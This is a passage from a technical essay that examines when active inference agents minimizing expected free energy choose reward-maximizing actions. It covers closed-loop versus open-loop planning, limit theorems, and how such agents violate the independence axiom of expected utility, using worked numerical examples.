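| Risk-minimizing planning | $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1}) - H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$ |
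| Full $G$-based planning | $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1}) - H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t) + 2H(o_t\mid s_t,\theta) - H(o_t\mid s_t)$ |

If the reward is log preference, cross-entropy planning maximizes expected reward as long as the agent's beliefs about what follows each action stay fixed at its model's predictions. If the agent can also adjust those beliefs, it favours gambles in the same way as an agent that conditions on success.

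Risk-minimizing planning adds a reward for unpredictable transitions to cross-entropy planning. When transitions are deterministic, this reward is zero and the two methods are the same. Only full $G$-based planning includes the observation terms. In the machine example, it ranks looking above staying, while the other three methods rank them equally.

To compute the result, Nuijten and colleagues introduce an auxiliary distribution for each entropy. The average of its negative logarithm is lowest when the distribution matches the agent's belief, and this minimum equals the entropy. This lets them use a modified form of belief propagation, a standard inference algorithm that passes messages between the parts of a model. But because some entropies have a plus sign and others a minus sign, the algorithm has to minimize over some auxiliary distributions and maximize over others. The usual convergence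 guarantees no longer apply, so they slow the updates to keep the algorithm stable.

### Must agents minimize G, or can it only be written this way?

The variational derivation shows that one can write $G$-based planning as free energy minimization, but not that an agent that minimizes free energy must plan this way, because one can write almost any planning method in the same form. For any score $K(\pi)$, even one that favors plans whose names come early in the alphabet, multiplying the model by $\exp(-K(\pi))$ adds the expected value of $K$ to the free energy. Replacing the three epistemic priors with their reciprocals would produce an agent that avoids information, and the machine agent would look with probability 0.41 instead of 0.59.

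The 2026 version acknowledges that the epistemic priors do not encode intuitive preferences and were constructed to make free energy decompose into $G$ and complexity. Nuijten and colleagues describe the choice of entropy terms as a modelling decision, separate from the choice of model, and say that everything specific to active inference lies in that decision.

De Vries and colleagues argue that a hand-written search through plans fits poorly with the free energy principle, whereas their method uses one process throughout. They also expect that an agent could interrupt the calculation at any time and still have a usable answer, and that the complexity term would account for limited computing resources. In the 2026 version, the agent's beliefs about states and actions also yield a policy, so it can plan how to respond to what happens. Both 2026 papers report grid-world tasks in which the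 added terms improved performance.

These are good reasons to use the method, but a derivation of $G$ would also need a reason for an agent to hold the epistemic priors. The 2026 version suggests that the prior over plans expresses a preference for flexibility, since it keeps many future states open. But a plan can have many possible outcomes because the agent has little control over them. This prior gives a coin toss more weight than a plan with a certain outcome, even if the agent can do nothing once the coin has landed.

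Minimizing the free energy of a model with preferences, without any correction, gives marginal inference. Maximizing expected reward requires one correction, which constrains beliefs about transitions to match the model. Planning with $G$ requires the same correction plus the epistemic terms. Free energy minimization therefore gives no reason to treat $G$ as the default objective and expected utility as $G$ with part of it removed.

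## When does active inference choose the reward-maximizing action?

Take an agent with a single choice to make and preferences of the form $C \propto \exp(\beta R)$. Let $\bar R(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ and $I(a)$ its expected information gain. Then $G(a) = -\beta \bar R(a) - I(a) + \ln Z$, and since $\ln Z$ is the same for every action, the agent prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

$$\beta\,[\bar R(a) - \bar R(b)] > I(b) - I(a)$$

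If all actions offer the same information gain, the right-hand side is zero and $G$ ranks the actions exactly as expected reward does, whatever the value of $\beta$. If information gain differs between actions, the two rankings still agree as long as no difference in information gain is large enough to outweigh a difference in expected reward.

A modeller doesn't need to compute any information gains to find a $\beta$ that guarantees the reward-maximizing action. An observation cannot yield more than $\ln n$ nats of information, where $n$ is the number of states or the number of observations, whichever is smaller. If the best action beats the next best by $\Delta$ in expected reward, the agent is guaranteed to choose the best action for any $\beta$ above $\ln n/\Delta$. In the machine example, $n$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is 0.0847, so the guarantee starts at 8.18, although the agent already switches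 to the best action at 4.34.

### When the agent sees the state

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* extends this reasoning to problems with several steps, assuming that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. In an MDP there is no ambiguity, so the $G$ of a plan is the divergence of the predicted path of states from the preferred one:

$$G(\pi) = D[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_\beta(s_{1:T})] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(s_{1:T})] - H[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)] + \text{constant}$$

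Here $R(s_{1:T})$ is the total reward along the path. The entropy takes the place of information gain because an agent that observes every state learns exactly what it could not predict. If every transition is deterministic and the agent knows where it starts, the entropy is zero, and $G$ ranks plans by total reward for any $\beta$.

With random transitions, the entropy can differ between plans, but it never exceeds $T\ln|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The reward term grows with $\beta$ and the entropy does not, so as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the plans that minimize $G$ maximize expected reward.

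Entropy then only breaks ties between plans with equal expected reward. Suppose one plan guarantees a prize and another leads to a coin toss between two different prizes of the same value. $G$ is 0.69 nats lower for the coin toss, so the agent chooses it however large $\beta$ is.

The value of $\beta$ that guarantees the best plan can be very large. With ten states, five steps and a gap of 0.01 between the best plan and the next best, the bound is $5\ln 10/0.01$, or about 1,151. At that value, the preference distribution makes a state worth 1 $10^{500}$ times as probable as a state worth 0. Double-precision floating-point numbers only go up to about $10^{308}$, so a program would have to work with logarithms. This bound covers the worst case, and many problems need a much smaller $\beta$.

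The result also depends on finding the best plan at each finite $\beta$ before taking the limit. If $\beta$ were set to infinity first, $C$ would give zero probability to every state except the most rewarding ones, and any plan that might pass through another state would have infinite $G$. For an agent three steps from its goal, every plan would have infinite $G$. In a finite problem, the choice stops changing once $\beta$ passes some threshold, so "infinite $\beta$" is shorthand for any value above that threshold.

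### A two-step failure

An agent that ranks plans perfectly can still take the wrong first action. For example, an agent might first choose between action $a$, which leads to state X or state Y with equal chance, and action $b$, which leads to state Z. The agent sees which state it has reached and then presses one of two buttons. In X the left button earns 1 and the right button earns nothing, and in Y the rewards are reversed. In Z either button earns 0.7.

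| Course of action | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Plan: $a$, then left | 0.5 |
| Plan: $a$, then right | 0.5 |
| Plan: $b$, then either button | 0.7 |
| Policy: $a$, then left in X and right in Y | 1.0 |

The best policy starts with $a$, even though the best plan starts with $b$. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* describes an everyday version in which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage on a short route. A planner that scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately may reject the route, even though a traveller who looked before turning would always get through.

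The standard active inference scheme gives each plan a probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$, adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that in the limit of large $\beta$ this scheme maximizes reward when the agent looks one step ahead, and explains that it can fail when the agent looks further ahead. In the example, the agent takes $b$. Replanning after every step does not help, because the agent would press the correct button after $a$ but has already chosen $b$.

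In the limit of large $\beta$, the standard scheme fails because no fixed plan can respond to X and Y differently. The paper instead attributes the failure to summing over plans, because the total for an action includes later choices that the agent would never make. But in this limit the plan with the highest expected reward dominates the sum, and the agent takes that plan's first action, so the summing cannot be the cause. When transitions are deterministic, the agent has nothing to respond to, so the best plan yields as much reward as the best policy, and the standard scheme succeeds at any horizon if $\beta$ is large enough.

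Adding up the plans' probabilities can cause mistakes at finite $\beta$, even in deterministic problems. In the earlier example of two rooms with ten buttons each, $G$ ranks the plans correctly at every positive $\beta$. But the second room has ten plans worth −1, while the first has one worth 0 and nine worth −5, so the standard scheme selects the second room until $\beta$ exceeds about 2.3. Multiplying $G$ by a further constant before taking exponentials can reduce this effect without changing the balance between reward and information.

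Raising $\beta$ can also make the standard scheme earn less. In the two-step example, a plan that starts with $a$ has a path entropy of $\ln 2$ and a plan that starts with $b$ has none. The agent therefore takes $a$ when

$$0.5\beta + 0.693 > 0.7\beta, \qquad\text{that is, when } \beta < 3.47$$

Having taken $a$, it sees the state, presses the correct button and earns 1. With a larger $\beta$ it takes $b$ and earns 0.7. At low $\beta$ the entropy bonus happens to make up for the agent's failure to anticipate that it will be able to respond to what it sees. (Many programs score each time step separately. They count this uncertainty twice, which doubles the threshold.)

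### Planning backwards

The standard remedy in decision theory is backward induction. The planner starts with the last decision and finds the best action in each state it might be in. It then uses the values of those actions to score the actions at the previous decision, and so on back to the present. In the example, X and Y are each worth 1 because the agent will press the correct button in either, and Z is worth 0.7. The agent therefore starts with $a$.

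Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, say that fixed plans fail because they violate Bellman's principle of optimality. The principle requires the remaining decisions to be the best ones from whatever state the first decision leads to. A plan to press left in both X and Y is the best continuation from X but the worst from Y.

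Sophisticated inference brings backward induction into active inference. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated agent has beliefs about beliefs. In an MDP, the score of an action is the risk of its immediate result plus the expected score of the best next action:

$$G(a_t\mid s_t) = D[Q(s_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)\,\|\,C_\beta(s_{t+1})] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)}\Big[\min_{a'} G(a'\mid s_{t+1})\Big]$$

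At the last decision the second term is absent.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, this recursion becomes backward induction and so maximizes expected reward over any finite horizon. The proof works backward from the last decision, which is a one-step problem and so maximizes reward when $\beta$ is large enough. If all later decisions maximize reward, the score of the present action is $-\beta$ times the reward it leads to under those decisions, plus terms that stay bounded. The present decision therefore also maximizes reward when $\beta$ is large enough. Among equally rewarding actions, the agent again chooses the one with the highest entropy over future states.

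At a finite $\beta$, sophisticated inference in an MDP is still backward induction, but with a modified reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that each action effectively earns its expected reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of the next state. The agent is therefore willing to give up some reward for unpredictable transitions. Suppose that action $b$ in the two-step example earned 1.1 instead of 0.7:

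| Certain reward from $b$ | Best first action | Standard scheme takes $a$ | Sophisticated inference takes $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $a$ | if $\beta < 3.47$ | at every $\beta$ |
| 1.1 | $b$ | if $\beta < 1.16$ | if $\beta < 6.93$ |

When $b$ earns 1.1, sophisticated inference needs a larger $\beta$ than the standard scheme to choose $b$, the correct action. The standard scheme values $a$ at only 0.5, so it chooses $a$ only if the entropy bonus outweighs a reward difference of 0.6. Sophisticated inference correctly values $a$ at 1, so the same bonus has to outweigh a difference of only 0.1.

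### Two tests of closed-loop planning

*Sophisticated Inference* introduces the method with a three-armed game. One of the left and right arms pays money and the other loses it, but the player does not know which is which and cannot switch between them after choosing one. The centre arm pays nothing but reveals which of the other two pays. According to the paper, the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

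Suppose the good arm gains 1 on average, the bad arm loses 1, and the player has two moves. Every fixed plan has an expected payoff of zero, so an expected utility maximizer choosing among fixed plans has no reason to prefer the centre arm. But the policy "pull the centre arm, then the arm it reveals" has an expected payoff of 1. An expected utility maximizer that plans in closed loop, choosing its second move after seeing the result of the first, therefore pulls the centre arm first.

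The standard scheme also pulls the centre arm if that arm is the most informative, since information breaks the tie between plans. If pulling the centre arm reduced the reward by 0.1, the plans would no longer tie. With a large enough $\beta$, the standard scheme would then avoid the centre arm and its expected winnings would be zero, whereas the best policy would win 0.9. The paper notes that, in the limit of large $\beta$, sophisticated inference recovers Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which plans in closed loop to maximize reward.

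*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* tests the difference between the schemes in a simulation called the Reactivity Maze. An agent moves around a ring of five locations, one of which is the goal. With its controls at their most reliable setting, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for ending at a wrong location. With less reliable controls, it tends to fall into a safe state with a reward of 0.33. A cue reveals which of two locations is the goal, but the move after the cue sends the agent to a random point on the ring. The right move then depends on where it lands, so no fixed plan works reliably.

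Over 100 episodes, sophisticated inference reached the correct goal 95% of the time and the standard scheme 12%. The standard scheme's average reward was 0.065, below the 0.33 available from the safe state. Another agent kept the information-seeking terms but planned in open loop, choosing its future actions independently of future states. It visited the cue in every episode but reached the goal in only 1%. These agents all had finite preferences, so the simulation does not test the limit theorem. It does show how much an agent can lose by planning in open loop, even when it seeks out the right information.

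Closed-loop planning takes a lot of computation if the agent searches forward through every possible future. With ten states, four actions and five steps, a full search tree has $40^5$, or about 102 million, paths. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) replaces the tree with a table of $G$ values for state–action pairs, which the agent fills in backwards from the last step. The table has 200 entries here. It is much smaller than the tree because many paths pass through the same states. This reduction is harder to achieve when the agent cannot see the state, because the table then needs entries for beliefs, and different histories usually lead to different beliefs.

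### When the agent cannot see the state

For POMDPs, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* uses risk over states plus ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(s_{1:T})] - H[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)] + \mathbb{E}\big[H[P(o_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T})]\big] + \text{constant}$$

The two entropy terms are bounded in a finite problem, so the argument about large $\beta$ still applies. If the agent's inference is exact, the plans that minimize $G$ are again among those that maximize expected reward. Like the MDP result, this compares plans only with other plans, so it does not show that the best plan is as good as the best policy.

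The tie-breaker is now the entropy of future states minus the ambiguity. Maximizing it doesn't always make observations as informative about the states as possible, although the paper interprets it that way. If a coin is tossed behind a screen that stays blank however the coin lands, the state has an entropy of $\ln 2$, and the ambiguity is zero because the blank screen is perfectly predictable. The tie-breaker is therefore $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, the same as for a coin toss the agent can watch, even though the agent learns nothing from the blank screen.

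The paper states the closed-loop result for POMDPs without giving it a separate theorem, but one can extend the proof by treating the agent's belief as the state. This works, as Rosas and colleagues explain, because the current belief summarizes everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the future, and the agent can update it one observation at a time. In a finite problem, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, so some finite $\beta$ is large enough for all of them.

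Exact inference is essential, because raising $\beta$ does not correct a wrong belief. The machine agent described earlier underreacts to its indicator, giving the indicated state a probability of 0.6 when it should give 0.9. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain reward of 0.7 and a bet that yields a reward of 1 if the indicator is right. The bet is worth 0.9, but the agent values it at 0.6 and so chooses the certain reward. A larger $\beta$ only makes it prefer the wrong option more strongly. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* acknowledges that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference, so how much reward it obtains in practice depends on how good the approximation is.

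### What the infinite limit proves

The limit theorems require only that the information and entropy terms be bounded. Suppose an agent maximizes $\beta$ times expected reward plus any bonus $B(\pi)$ that always lies between $-M$ and $M$. If the best plan's expected reward exceeds the next best's by $\Delta$, the agent chooses the best plan whenever $\beta > 2M/\Delta$. The same theorem would hold for an agent that subtracted the information gain, and so avoided learning, or for one with a small fixed preference for plans that begin by turning left.

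The theorems therefore show that a modeller can build a reward maximizer from $G$ by making the agent's preferences sharp enough and letting it plan in closed loop. They do not support the information term, because the limit removes its influence except in ties. They also do not determine in general whether an agent whose $\beta$ is 1 or 4 maximizes reward. That depends on how the differences in reward compare with the differences in information, as in the one-step criterion.

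Increasing $\beta$ toward the limit does not always bring the standard agent closer to maximizing reward. In the two-step example with $b$ worth 0.7, the agent earns 1 at a $\beta$ of 3 but 0.7 at a $\beta$ of 4, and no higher $\beta$ brings its reward back to 1. With sophisticated inference in an MDP, a higher $\beta$ never lowers expected reward, because the agent maximizes $\beta$ times reward plus a bonus that, for each policy, does not change with $\beta$.

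### Guarantees at a finite β

Wei asks how much reward an agent loses by minimizing $G$ when it cannot see the state. Wei compares three agents that all update their beliefs as observations arrive. The first follows the Bayes-optimal policy. The second maximizes expected reward but plans in open loop, as if it would learn nothing more. The third also plans in open loop but adds expected information gain to its reward, which makes it a standard active inference agent.

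Wei derives an upper limit on how far the second and third agents fall short of the first. Both limits grow with the information that the Bayes-optimal agent expects to gain, but adding information gain to the reward lowers the rate. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor (a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value) and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the two rates, leaving out a common factor, are

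$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{reward only}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{reward plus information gain}}$$

When the largest reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the information bonus lowers the rate from 90 to 80. When the discount factor is 0.99, the bonus lowers the rate from 9,900 to 9,800, an improvement of about 1%.

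This result agrees with the two-step example, in which a bonus for unpredictability corrected the choice of an open-loop planner. But it is weak evidence about agents in general, because a lower upper bound on a loss does not mean the loss is lower. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, which is impossible with fewer than eight states or eight observations, and that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from pursuing information at the expense of reward. Wei calls the assumptions conservative.

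The argument does not apply to sophisticated inference. A sophisticated agent already anticipates how it will use what it learns, so its reward term, computed with closed-loop beliefs, matches the Bayes-optimal calculation exactly. Adding information gain makes the agent's objective differ from the Bayes-optimal one. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task if $\beta$ is too low.

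A different kind of guarantee applies when the agent does not know how good its actions are and has to find out by trying them. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\kappa\, I(x) - \mathbb{E}[h(x)]$$

where $h$ is the agent's estimate of its regret, meaning how far the outcome falls short of the best one. The curiosity coefficient $\kappa$ is the weight on information, so it corresponds to $1/\beta$. Their condition is that $\kappa$ is at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected regret to information gain among the available actions. If one action has an expected regret of 0.3 and yields 0.1 nats, and another has a regret of 0.1 and yields 0.02 nats, the ratios are 3 and 5. The agent then needs a $\kappa$ of at least 3, or a $\beta$ of at most one third.

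When the condition holds, at least one action has a score of zero or more, and so does the action the agent chooses. The regret it expects from that action is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the information it expects to gain. Since only a limited amount of information is available, this limits the total regret. The limit is proportional to $\kappa$, so too much curiosity raises it. The full result, for unknown functions modelled by a Gaussian process, adds one term for noisy observations and another for errors in the regret estimate. If those errors do not shrink over time, the agent's average regret need not fall to zero.

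Li and colleagues' guarantee fails in the limit of infinite $\beta$, where $\kappa$ is zero, unless some action already has an expected regret of zero. The limit theorems and this guarantee concern different agents. In the limit theorems, the agent knows how the world works and can plan many steps ahead, so information that does not lead to reward is a distraction. The agent in *Curiosity is Knowledge* looks only one step ahead in a world it has yet to learn about, and only the information term raises an action's score for improving later choices.

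## Do the choices of an expected free energy minimizer fit the axioms of expected utility?

The limit theorems apply to a fixed set of plans, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover every possible lottery. An agent might therefore choose the reward-maximizing plan in every problem a modeller gives it and still have no utility function.

An agent that sees outcomes exactly and minimizes $G$ satisfies completeness and transitivity, because $G$ assigns each lottery a number, but it violates independence. It satisfies continuity if the preference distribution $C$ gives every outcome a positive probability. If $C$ gave an outcome zero probability, any lottery that included it would have infinite $G$, so no such lottery could be exactly as good as a middling prize.

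### A coin toss that beats both of its prizes

Suppose there are two outcomes and $C = (0.6, 0.4)$.

| Lottery | Expected log preference | Entropy | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome for certain | −0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Second outcome for certain | −0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Fair coin between them | −0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 |

The agent prefers the first outcome to the second. Mixing each with the first outcome in equal parts leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the fair coin flip between the two outcomes. The independence axiom therefore requires the agent to prefer the first outcome to the coin flip, but the agent prefers the coin flip.

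No utility function over the two outcomes can reproduce this ranking. The expected utility of the coin is the average of the two utilities, so it cannot exceed the larger one. $G$ is the same kind of average minus the coin's entropy, $\ln 2$.

A larger inverse temperature $\beta$ makes the violation smaller but does not remove it. If $C$ gives the better outcome a probability of 0.999, the agent still prefers a 99.9% chance of that outcome to getting it for certain, by 0.001 nats. This is compatible with the limit theorems because a finite problem may not include that gamble.

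Violating independence can lead an agent to pay fees for nothing. Suppose every trade has a fee worth 0.1 nats of log preference. An agent that owns the first outcome pays to exchange it for the coin toss, since $G$ falls from 0.511 to 0.120, including the fee. If the coin gives it the second outcome, it pays again to swap back to the first. It has then paid two fees to return to where it started, and it would pay for the toss again. An expected utility maximizer would refuse the first trade.

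The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping independence makes an agent neither irrational nor exploitable. An agent can indeed avoid this trap by judging the whole sequence of trades by what it will own at the end. It would then either keep whatever the coin gave it or never toss. The usual active inference agent doesn't do this, because it scores the outcome at every time step and so gets credit for each toss. The post also recommends ergodicity economics, which derives how an agent should evaluate gambles from the random process it lives in. The post's arguments for relaxing independence in general don't justify the particular way that $G$ relaxes it.

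### Matching a target

Suppose a courier company uses an active inference agent to choose delivery routes, and $C$ gives successful delivery a probability of 0.9. If the agent can observe without error whether each parcel arrives, it prefers a route that succeeds 90% of the time, with a $G$ of zero, to one that always succeeds, with a $G$ of 0.105. It would even prefer a route that succeeds 74% of the time to the one that always succeeds. The machine agent similarly chose the switch that matched its preferences.

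Now suppose that every parcel arrives, but the tracking page shows "delivered" only some of the time. The agent's preferences are about what the page shows.

| Chance of seeing success | $G$ if deliveries are random | $G$ if only the page is random |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.154 | 0.765 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 0.545 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 0.105 |

When the page is unreliable, the agent prefers to see success every time. The risk is the same as before, but the page's randomness now counts as ambiguity, which adds back exactly the entropy that risk subtracted. Expected free energy therefore reduces to negative expected log preference, which is linear in the probabilities, so the agent satisfies independence as long as it compares only lotteries whose randomness lies entirely in the observation.

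Between these extremes, whether the violation occurs depends on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose a light shows the agent which side the fair coin from the first example landed on, with 90% accuracy, and the agent's preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 apply to the light. The toss then has a $G$ of 0.345, and getting the better side for certain has a higher $G$ of 0.551, so the agent still prefers the toss. It stops preferring the toss when the light's accuracy falls below about 70%.

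Gottwald and Braun make the same point with a choice between a predictable action and a random one. When they keep the predicted observations fixed and change only how observations depend on hidden states, the agent's preference between the actions changes completely. This is a problem for applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, even before considering the independence axiom. The theorem treats two lotteries with the same outcomes and probabilities as one lottery, but if outcomes are observations, $G$ can rank that lottery in two different places.

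Matching is hard to justify as satisficing. Gottwald and Braun suggest that a spread-out preference distribution might describe a satisficer, a decision-maker who accepts a wide range of outcomes. But a satisficer who is content with 90% success would also be content with 100%, whereas the courier's agent is willing to give something up to avoid the perfect route.

A modeller can reduce the problem by concentrating $C$ on the goal. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared such "hard" goals with "soft" ones that spread probability over several squares of a three-by-three grid. The agents saw their position exactly but had to learn how their actions moved them. When they had a target square for each step, all ten agents with hard goals reached the final square in every episode from the eighth onwards, while some with soft goals still failed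 occasionally after the main learning phase. When they had only the final target, agents with soft goals reached it slightly more often, 15% of the time against 14.2% for those with hard goals.

These failures are not evidence of target matching, because moves in the grid were deterministic. Once an agent has learned them, each plan leads to one predicted square, so there is no entropy to reward. More likely causes are unfinished learning, the bonus for learning about the moves, and the way the agents combined plans.

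### Attitudes to risk

Economists call an agent risk-averse if it prefers receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble. Active inference papers usually use the term differently, to mean keeping the divergence called risk low. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, for example, connects "risk-averse" policies with low expected complexity.

An agent that minimizes $G$ can be strongly risk-loving in the economist's sense. Kuhn's paraglider example doesn't show this, because its two options, a 60% chance of climbing a 1-kilometre mountain and a 40% chance of climbing a 1.5-kilometre one, have the same entropy, 0.673 nats.

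Suppose we add a hill that the paraglider is certain to climb, and that log preference rises by 1 for each kilometre of height. Leaving out the constant $\ln Z$, the lower mountain has a $G$ of $-0.6-0.673=-1.273$. The hill's $G$ is minus its height, so it would have to be 1.273 kilometres high to be as good. The agent would therefore turn down a guaranteed flight from 1.2 kilometres for a gamble whose best result is 1 kilometre. No expected utility maximizer whose utility increases with height would do this, however risk-seeking it was.

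Making the utility concave helps only up to a point. If $\ln C$ is proportional to the square root of height, an expected utility maximizer prefers a certain 0.6-kilometre hill to the 60% chance at 1 kilometre, whatever the scale of its utilities. The active inference agent prefers the hill only if

$$\beta\,(\sqrt{0.6} - 0.6) > 0.673, \qquad\text{that is, if } \beta > 3.85$$

Its attitude to risk therefore depends on the scale of its preferences as well as their curvature.

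Kuhn doubts that active inference may use a concave $\ln C$. Kuhn argues that preferences built directly from rewards match an economic agent's only if that agent's utility is linear in reward. Giving each agent its own utility function would avoid this restriction, but Kuhn thinks it conflicts with the physicalist philosophy behind active inference. However, modellers already choose $C$ separately for each agent, and the definition of $G$ doesn't require $\ln C$ to be linear in height or money. The objection is stronger against someone who wants to derive $C$ from physics.

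### Kuhn's bridge through bounded rationality

Kuhn also tries to get from expected utility to $G$ by limiting how much an agent can deliberate. As in the model of limited deliberation that Gottwald and Braun describe, the agent maximizes expected utility minus a cost. Here the cost is $1/\beta$ times the divergence of a distribution $Q(s\mid a)$ over the results of an action from a reference distribution $P(s\mid a)$. The best choice of $Q$ is

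$$P^*(s\mid a) = \frac{P(s\mid a)\exp(\beta U(s))}{Z(a)}$$

Kuhn then treats $P^*$ as the agent's preference distribution and assumes that it is the same for every action. Solving for $U$ and substituting it into the objective gives $-\frac{1}{\beta}D[Q\,\|\,P^*]$ plus a constant. Maximizing this minimizes the divergence of the agent's forecast $Q$ from its preferences $P^*$, which in an MDP is $G$. Kuhn concludes that the two kinds of agent behave identically in MDPs.

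The algebra is exact given the assumption, but the assumption does a lot of work. Different actions normally have different results, so $P^*$ and $Z(a)$ normally differ between actions too, and the "constant" is not constant. If the bounded agent instead finds the best $Q$ for each action and compares the values it obtains, it scores each action by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}_{P(s\mid a)}\big[\exp(\beta U(s))\big]$$

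With $\beta = 1$ and utility equal to height, the lower mountain scores 0.71 and the higher one 0.87, so the bounded agent climbs the higher mountain, whereas the agent that minimizes $G$ is indifferent. The bounded agent also satisfies all four axioms, because it ranks actions by the expectation of a fixed function, $\exp(\beta U)$.

The result is $G$ exactly when the reference distribution is uniform for every action and $Q$ is the agent's actual forecast. The deliberation cost is then a constant minus the forecast's entropy, all divided by $\beta$. Kuhn's final formula for $P^*$, which is $\exp(U)$ divided by its sum, implicitly assumes the uniform reference distribution. But this deliberation cost is higher when the agent's future is more predictable, which is hard to recognize as a cost of thinking.

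Kuhn finds that in POMDPs the same steps lead to the Free Energy of the Expected Future instead of $G$. This quantity equals $G$ minus the ambiguity. Kuhn describes the bounded agent as keeping its options open, but leaving out the ambiguity only makes noisy observations more attractive, as in the machine example. Kenny reports a similar mismatch when a single divergence is used for both perception and action. For perception, the divergence agrees with variational free energy, but for action it differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term.

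### Can the reward depend on beliefs?

A defender of $G$ could reply that these examples describe the outcomes too narrowly. If the agent values learning, what it learns should be part of the outcome. Wei shows how to do this by rewriting active inference as an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs. For a belief $b$ and an action $a$, the reward is

$$R(b,a) = \mathbb{E}[\ln C(o')] + \text{expected information gain}$$

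where $o'$ is the next observation. In the standard scheme, the belief then moves to the agent's forecast of the next state, without taking the observation into account. The plan with the lowest $G$ collects the most total reward in this MDP.

For the coin toss, this amounts to giving each outcome a utility that depends on how much the agent expected it:

$$u(o,Q) = \ln C(o) - \ln Q(o)$$

The first outcome has a utility of −0.511 when the agent was certain of it and 0.182 when it came from a fair coin. The second outcome has a utility of −0.223 when it came from the coin. The coin's expected utility is therefore −0.020, which equals $-G$ for the coin, and the agent that prefers the coin is now maximizing an expected utility.

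However, redescribing the outcomes this way leaves the preference that broke independence unchanged and removes most of the axiom's content. Independence applies when the same prize appears both on its own and in a mixture, but getting the first outcome for certain and getting it from a toss now count as different prizes. A lottery between two outcomes that the agent was certain of is also impossible if the agent knows about the lottery.

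Belief-dependent rewards also have uses outside active inference. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the ρPOMDP, whose reward is a function $\rho$ of the agent's belief. An ordinary POMDP rewards the agent according to the actual state and its action, so the expected reward is linear in the belief. Such a reward cannot express the aim of knowing where a hidden object is, because an agent may know this without ever seeing the object, for example after searching every other place.

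The paper considers the objection that information is only ever a means to an end, so any well-defined problem should fit an ordinary POMDP. It answers that designers sometimes separate finding information from using it, as in surveillance or in exploring an unknown area, where nobody knows in advance how the findings will be used. It also mentions the alternative of including the agent's whole history in the state. Rewards could then depend on what the agent has seen, but the number of states would explode.

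$G$ does not fit neatly into this framework. Araya-López and colleagues concentrate on rewards that are convex in the belief, which are higher for beliefs close to certainty. They prove that the value of a belief is then also convex, which lets them adapt existing POMDP algorithms. Wei proves that the reward in $G$ is instead concave. It is a reward for becoming certain, so an agent that is already certain gets none.

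One belief-dependent reward is the amount by which the entropy of the agent's next belief is below that of even odds. If the agent starts at even odds, looking at the 90% accurate indicator is worth 0.368 nats under both this reward and $G$. If the agent already gives one state a probability of 0.9, looking is worth 0.514 nats under this reward but only 0.146 under $G$, because the reward also counts what the agent already knew, while $G$ counts only what it learns by looking.

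### Does this make the claim trivial?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows anything to count as an outcome, so a utility function over beliefs is legitimate. But if outcomes may include the agent's beliefs or the action it took, any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

The same flexibility works in the other direction, as in the claim that reinforcement learning agents are active inference agents with implicit preferences. Each theory can include the other as a special case if active inference theorists may choose the preference distribution after seeing the behaviour and expected utility theorists may choose what counts as an outcome.

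Wei's reward is more informative than that, because the formula determines it completely once the modeller has chosen $C$ and the agent's model. It predicts, for example, that the agent will pay for the toss of a fair coin but not for the toss of a coin that always lands heads. But this prediction comes from the formula for information gain, and the statement that the agent maximizes expected utility adds nothing to it.

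A more substantial test is whether an ordinary reward, one that depends only on the state and the agent's actions, would produce the same choices. It can when the information is about a fact that is already settled, such as the machine's state. Suppose the agent must finish by reporting a probability for each state, and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Under this reward, called the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest report maximizes the agent's expected score. At even odds the agent expects a score of −0.693, and after looking at the indicator it expects −0.325. Looking is therefore worth 0.368 nats, which is exactly the information gain. Similarly, according to Araya-López and colleagues, an ordinary POMDP can represent medical diagnosis by rewarding a correct final guess.

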